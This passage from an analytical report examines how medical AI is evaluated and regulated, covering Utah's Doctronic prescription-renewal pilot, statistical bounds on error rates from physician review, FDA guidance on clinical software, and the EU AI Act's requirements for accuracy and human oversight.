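Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so the five-month results probably cover no more than 250 patients. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 180, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure is about 86% to 94%. If there were 100 requests, the interval would be about 82% to 96%.

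### Why the earlier figure was 99.2%

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 98.0% to 99.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this result and the 91%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors.

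The two figures measure different things. In the study, the AI and the clinician agreed on the most likely diagnosis in only 81% of cases. Their treatment plans could match far more often because different diagnoses can lead to the same advice, such as rest and fluids for two different viral infections. Renewing a drug for a chronic condition depends more on details such as a recent kidney test. The study therefore provided little evidence about renewals, even if its results were sound.

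Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* also relied on a single physician's judgment for some of its conclusions. That physician reviewed the 97 cases in which the leading diagnoses differed and considered the AI's diagnosis better in 36.1% of them.

### Agreement without a correct answer

When a physician agrees with the AI, both may be wrong for the same reason. In an invented example, a woman takes lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise blood potassium. She tells the chatbot that her last blood test was fine, but the test was two years ago and her potassium is now dangerously high. The AI recommends renewing her prescriptions, a physician who reads the same conversation agrees, and the case counts as a success.

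This is a limitation of the published figures, because the physicians judged renewals on the information that the AI had gathered. The academic physicians in the Nigerian study had a similar problem when they rated care plans from written notes. A reviewer with the patient's full record could check the date of the blood test. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to existing health records a condition of the pilot. The slides for the medical board list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

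Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong either. A physician who asks for another test may be sensibly careful or may be delaying a drug that the patient needs. Utah would have to check the test result or what happened to the patient to find out which.

The agreement lists several measures for the reviews, including the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum for any of them. A later pilot with the company Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

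Doctronic's 91% would fail this test, but so would a physician if two physicians agree only 88% of the time. A strict pass mark can reward lenient reviewing, especially when the company employs the reviewers. Utah could instead have outside physicians identify serious errors, limit the number allowed, and treat ordinary differences of opinion separately.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses where necessary, and check for side effects and interactions. Without this, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

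The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They offered to go through the data with the board and said that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before moving to the second phase.

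This is a good answer to the claim that patients were already receiving unsupervised renewals, but it does not settle whether later patients should receive them. That question was the main concern of the American College of Physicians, which objected to any renewal that an AI approves without a physician reviewing it at the time.

In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, Doctronic counters that requiring a physician for every renewal would make the doctor shortage permanent. The company attributes 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In its proposal, it also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

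The AI should be compared with current practice, but the pilot has no comparison group. Many people miss doses for reasons other than an expired prescription, so the number of deaths from missed doses does not show how many the AI could prevent. About three months after the launch, the state acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

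The same update reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had classed its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These results are mildly reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but they are much less informative about the AI alone, because a physician could stop any dangerous renewal before it reached a patient.

### What a clean record can prove

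Suppose that physicians review n renewals and find no serious error, meaning one that could do the patient major harm. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each renewal has the same probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule also gives the 2.3% quoted earlier for 130 answers with no faults.

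The rule assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). These are the results for perfect reviewers and for reviewers who catch 60%:

| Renewals with no serious error found | Bound, perfect reviewers | Bound, reviewers who catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 0.4% |
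| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

A record of 1,000 renewals with no serious errors is compatible with as many as 300 serious errors in the next 100,000. This figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, perfect reviewers would need to check 30,000 cases and find no serious errors, while reviewers who catch 60% of such errors would need to check 50,000 and find none. If perfect reviewers found one serious error, they would need about 47,000 cases.

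The share of errors that reviewers catch is also uncertain. In the earlier hospital example, raters found 12 of 20 planted errors, so their detection rate could be as low as 39%. At that rate, 250 reviews that found no serious errors would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 3% of cases. Doctronic could make this bound much more informative by reporting how often reviewers catch planted errors, such as dangerous drug interactions in invented patients.

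The number of relevant cases in the first phase is also smaller than 250. If each patient makes one request and the AI recommends renewal in 72% of cases, physicians review only 180 renewals that the AI would issue. If they find no serious errors in these, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 1.7%, or 2.8% if reviewers catch 60% of such errors.

### When the bound does not apply

The calculation applies to future patients only if they resemble those in the sample. The first people to try an AI service may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones. The mix of drugs could change too. With 192 drugs and 250 patients, some drugs will probably not appear in the first phase, and Doctronic hopes to add others later.

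Errors must also be independent. Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients quickly return for a second or third prescription. If 250 patients renew two drugs each, physicians review 500 renewals, but if the AI handles a patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may get both renewals wrong. The 500 reviews then provide less evidence than reviews of 500 different patients would. A faulty rule about one drug could also affect everyone who takes it, while reviews of the other 191 drugs would not reveal the problem.

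Finally, the system must stay the same. Doctronic's proposal describes regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications. If the system began to approve every request that physicians said it had been too cautious about, approvals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests, and roughly one approval in nine would be of a kind that the AI had never made before. The earlier clean record wouldn't cover these renewals, although the physicians' verdicts would be some evidence in their favour.

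A company need not restart the review process after a small correction. It could rerun the new version on all the earlier requests and have physicians review every case in which the decision changed. A new underlying model would justify more checks, including a new period of physician review before renewals reach the pharmacy.

### Moving from full review to sampling

Releasing the system in stages limits the harm while evidence builds up. In the first phase, a physician can stop a bad renewal. In the second, the patient may already have the tablets, but a prompt review can still prevent weeks of harm. The second phase also lets researchers study what happens when the AI acts alone, provided that someone follows up with the patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns about, but not to contact every patient to ask.

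Sampling in the third phase can track a fairly common error, but it catches few individual dangerous renewals. If physicians review 5% of renewals and notice 60% of the errors in them, they will catch 3% of all errors. With a 10% sample, they will catch 6%.

Reviewing only a sample of renewals can also be a slow way to discover that an update has gone wrong. In an invented example, the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, and an update raises its rate of serious errors to 1%. Physicians review 100 renewals a month and notice 60% of the serious errors in their sample. They have a 45% chance of finding at least one in the first month and an 84% chance by the end of the third month. By the end of that third month, about 60 patients will have received a seriously wrong renewal.

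Physicians could find problems sooner by reviewing more renewals of high-risk drugs, and more renewals of all drugs in the weeks after an update. The agreement also provides for a language model to review every interaction. The model could direct physicians to suspicious cases, but someone would first have to test how many dangerous renewals it catches. Physicians would still need to review a random sample to find errors the model misses.

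### Events since July 2026

In early July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still approving every renewal. By then the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. It had also removed one drug from the list and changed the terms and conditions to clarify who is liable, according to its slides.

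Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The state and the company can amend the plan in writing, so the difference may reflect an amendment or a reporting error. If physicians reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals and found no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

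The pilot is also limited by time, since the agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026 and it allows only one extension of up to 12 months. If the pilot attracted no more than 250 patients in its first seven months, the next 1,000 would take at least 28 months at the same pace, which is longer than the extension. At that pace, 30,000 patients would take 70 years. Demand could grow quickly once patients no longer have to wait for a physician, but the AI would then be handling most of its cases while there was still little evidence.

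On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots: first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that this round includes evaluators from outside the companies.

Nolla Health's acne pilot also has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Its contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), addresses two criticisms of the Doctronic pilot. Nolla Health may not disclaim liability for medical harm caused by its AI, and it must supply data for validation by state-vetted auditors. But an AI that writes a first prescription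 must diagnose the patient, whereas a renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision. Even a long, clean record on renewals would therefore be weak evidence that an AI can safely start treatment.

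## What medical device law and the EU AI Act ask for

Utah's waiver suspends only state rules. If medical software counts as a medical device, federal law may still require the company selling it to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the software is safe and effective. Clinicians' ratings can be part of that evidence. The FDA does not review evidence for software that is not a device.

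### When software counts as a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software may not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

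The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from 6 January, explains how the agency applies these conditions. According to the training provider CITI Program, software that advises patients or caregivers is generally a device. A tool like the one in the Kenyan trial could therefore be exempt in the United States if it showed clinicians the reasons for its advice, but a symptom checker for patients probably could not.

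The FDA's new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency issued the guidance without public comment and that the text never specifically mentions AI.

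The exemption relies on a clinician checking recommendations during use instead of on evidence gathered before release. This is a reasonable safeguard against bad recommendations, because a clinician who sees the reasons for a recommendation can reject it. It is much weaker against omissions like those in NOHARM, because a sound explanation of one action does not show the clinician that another is missing.

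Whether software is a device also depends on what the company says it is for. Many people ask general chatbots medical questions, but a company that doesn't offer its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment can argue that it is not selling a device.

### Clinicians' verdicts as a reference standard

For software that is a medical device, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on clinicians' judgements. The agency issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025, and it appears to still be a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could depart from them if they met the law in another way.

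The draft defines a reference standard as the best available representation of the truth about each case. If clinicians set that standard, the company should report how they did it:

| What the company should report | Example |
|---|---|
| The grading instructions and the information clinicians saw | Yu and colleagues wrote a framework for each kidney disease question |
| The number of clinicians and their qualifications | NOHARM used 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists |
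| Blinding | VERA-MH's clinicians did not know which chatbot they were rating, but Utah's physicians checked recommendations the AI had already made |
| How it combined their verdicts | VERA-MH took the majority of three |
| How far clinicians disagreed with each other or with their own earlier verdicts | HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but none judged a case twice |

The FDA also recommends that people who label data work independently, without knowing each other's decisions. By that standard, the Hong Kong panel should have voted on safety before discussing it.

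The draft sets no minimum number of clinicians and no minimum level of agreement. Under the draft, the company should instead assess whether the disagreement is within commonly accepted standards for that kind of measurement. Such standards may exist for measuring a tumour on a scan, but there are none for judging whether a chatbot gave a parent safe advice. A company whose raters had a kappa of 0.36 could point out that agreement among HealthBench's physicians was no higher.

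Some of the draft's other advice would improve most of the chatbot studies. The FDA advises companies to set their criteria for success before the study and to judge the result by its confidence interval, not by the average alone. They should also check whether the software discards difficult cases. The FDA gives the example of two skin disease apps with the same diagnostic model, where one looks more accurate only because it rejects more photographs as poor quality. It suggests recalculating the results as if the software had got every rejected case wrong.

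A chatbot can gain the same advantage by not answering fully, which kept Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate low in the 2024 legal study.

### Reader studies and free text

In a reader study, many clinicians judge many cases with and without the device, and researchers compare both sets of judgements with the reference standard. According to the FDA's draft, these studies are typically the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. They measure how well the clinician and the software perform together, which tests of the software alone do not measure.

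In an invented example, 12 radiologists each read the same 200 chest X-rays twice, several weeks apart, once with software that marks suspicious areas and once without it. Biopsies have confirmed cancer in 100 of the patients, and long follow-up has ruled it out in the others. On average, the radiologists find 74 of the cancers without the software and 81 with it, while false alarms rise from 10 to 11. Because every radiologist reads every X-ray both ways, neither a strict reader nor a batch of easy cases can explain the improvement.

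This design works well because the software marks a given X-ray in the same way for every reader and the biopsy shows who was right. With a chatbot, each clinician asks a different question and gets a different answer. Treatment plans also have no equivalent of a biopsy, so other clinicians have to rate them, and their mistakes make a real benefit harder to detect.

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of sound plans from 70% to 80%. If raters misjudge 15% of the sound plans and 15% of the unsound ones, they will record a smaller rise, from 64% to 71%. A study with these raters would need about 700 plans in each group to detect the improvement, compared with about 290 if the raters were perfect. These estimates use the formula used for the Kenyan trial and treat each plan as independent.

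NOHARM's crossover study was close to a reader study for free text, but it used the specialists' list of rated actions as the reference standard instead of a biopsy. Researchers could also show every clinician the same stored answer. That would keep the output fixed, but clinicians would no longer ask the question themselves, which is the step where many participants in the Oxford study went wrong.

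### What the FDA's advisers said

The Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the FDA, discussed generative AI devices at a meeting that began on 20 November 2024. According to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the FDA suggested in a summary for the meeting that existing quantitative tests may not be enough to ensure safe use and that qualitative methods could help.

*New FDA Panel Weighs In on Regulating* (2024) reports that the committee recommended a small set of widely accepted metrics and methods. The committee also wanted standard definitions of terms such as "hallucination", because inconsistent definitions had caused trouble during its meeting, and it saw a lack of adequate study designs for testing these devices in clinical use. These requests are sensible, since researchers have had the same trouble with words such as "coherence" and "usefulness". But a shared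 metric alone would not make results comparable, as the differences between HealthBench's graders show.

The committee's second meeting on the subject, in November 2025, concerned mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, the experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription products with clinical oversight, and to set a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness products. Both distinctions matter for someone at risk of suicide, because a consumer chatbot may respond to them without a clinician ever seeing what it said.

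On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) followed these meetings with a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency proposes to judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of a wrong output. For example, software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat may be less risky than software that starts a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, as MedTech Dive reports. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) says in its account of the paper that functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to spot errors.

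Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper compares evaluating a device with the way clinicians earn their credentials. A company would first run benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five ways to do this: tests on past cases, silent running alongside normal care, standardised patients, adjudication by clinicians, and prospective studies. Human ratings would therefore be a recognised part of the evaluation. The comparison with clinicians has limits, however, because every model in NOHARM did worse when researchers added irrelevant details, which would rarely make a doctor who has passed an exam change a treatment plan.

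The FDA's discussion paper is not yet policy. Its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not even draft guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The paper also doesn't settle which chatbots are medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

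### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

The closest candidate is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app calculates their insulin instructions from a plan their clinician has set.

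In June 2026, according to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA's published decision does not mention a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics could not tell whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one. MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Whether that is correct depends on what UpDoc's cleared version contains.

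Two other products have a weaker status. Limbic's Unpacked is on the market under an FDA pilot that allows some of the evidence to come after launch, but the FDA has not authorised it (Innolitics). A generative model for chest X-rays received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). This can speed up a review, but it is not a clearance.

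The FDA cleared UpDoc based on software documentation and studies in which patients and clinicians showed that they could use the app safely, not on clinicians' ratings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable".

That is defensible for the dose, because fixed rules calculate it and the company is not allowed to change this under the update plan that the FDA approved. The conversation is harder to trust. If a patient says "180 yesterday, 120 today" and the app records 180 as today's reading, the correct rules will produce the wrong dose. Raters could check for such errors against a recording with little disagreement. A published error rate for this step would have been easy to produce and more informative than general ratings of the conversations.

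### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need approval from an independent body. EU device law generally requires such approval for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, including much of the software for clinicians that US law exempts. The second is a list of sensitive uses, such as triaging emergency patients and helping judges research and apply the law. A research tool for law firms is not on this list, but the same tool could be high-risk if the vendor sold it to courts.

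Three articles bear most directly on the quality of answers:

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Which metrics and thresholds to use, and who judges the answers |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it | How many errors the overseers must catch |
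| 15, accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state the level and the metrics in the instructions | What level is appropriate and how to measure it |

None of these articles mentions raters, rubrics or inter-rater agreement, but a provider can choose to use clinicians' ratings as evidence under Articles 9 and 15.

This makes it easy for providers to choose figures that make their systems look good. For instance, a provider could report hallucinations per sentence instead of per note, which made the rate look low in Asgari and colleagues' study.

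The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices may face different rules, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply directly.

### Rating before release and oversight in use

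Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act concern how a system performs in general, while Article 14 concerns the people who oversee it in use. Raters who judge a sample of answers before release can estimate how often the system is wrong, but they cannot protect a patient who receives a wrong answer after release. An overseer might, but the overseer's work does not reveal the error rate, because nobody counts the errors the overseer misses.

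A low override rate is ambiguous. If clinicians override 5% of a tool's answers at one hospital and 1% at another, the second hospital may have easier cases or less attentive clinicians.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether those people catch errors. Article 9 might require this, since providers must test the system to choose suitable measures for reducing risk, and oversight is one of those measures. A provider could plant errors in a set of answers and count how many of them typical users notice. The FDA's draft comes closer to recommending such a test, because it recommends testing the person and the device together where a person makes the final decision.

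The AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers in one case. When certain systems identify someone from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers set no such minimum for medical or legal answers.

### The missing technical standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding duties.

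The drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management and the two parts of prEN 18229, one on human oversight and the other on accuracy. The programme also includes an international standard, ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of software that processes language. Rules about raters would probably fit best in that standard.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their lateness was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The first draft went out for public comment in October 2025, but it covers companies' quality management, not the accuracy of answers. That month, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

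### Flexible rules or minimum evidence

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rules that depend on a device's risk but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. UpDoc illustrates the case for flexibility, because having physicians rate its conversations for empathy would have added cost without making the insulin doses safer. A fixed list of tests could also quickly become outdated, and companies could learn to pass it without improving their products.

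The case for a fixed minimum is that companies otherwise choose their own evidence, as Doctronic did when it used a study of urgent care to support its proposal for prescription renewals. Flexible rules also make it hard for hospitals to compare products, since every vendor can report a different measure. The United States is moving towards fewer fixed expectations. In January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

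A minimum evaluation need not take long. If careful raters find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such errors. Physicians in the CQA-Eval study took four minutes per answer, so each rater would need about 20 hours at that pace.

The right threshold depends on the product. Serious errors in 1% of answers might be tolerable in a tool if a specialist checks every output, but they would be alarming in a chatbot that advises millions of patients directly. The better compromise is probably to let the threshold vary with the risk but require the same evaluation method for all products. Every company whose software gives medical advice in free text would have independent clinicians rate a random sample of the software's answers, and publish the raw counts, the disagreements between raters and the share of planted errors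 that the raters caught.
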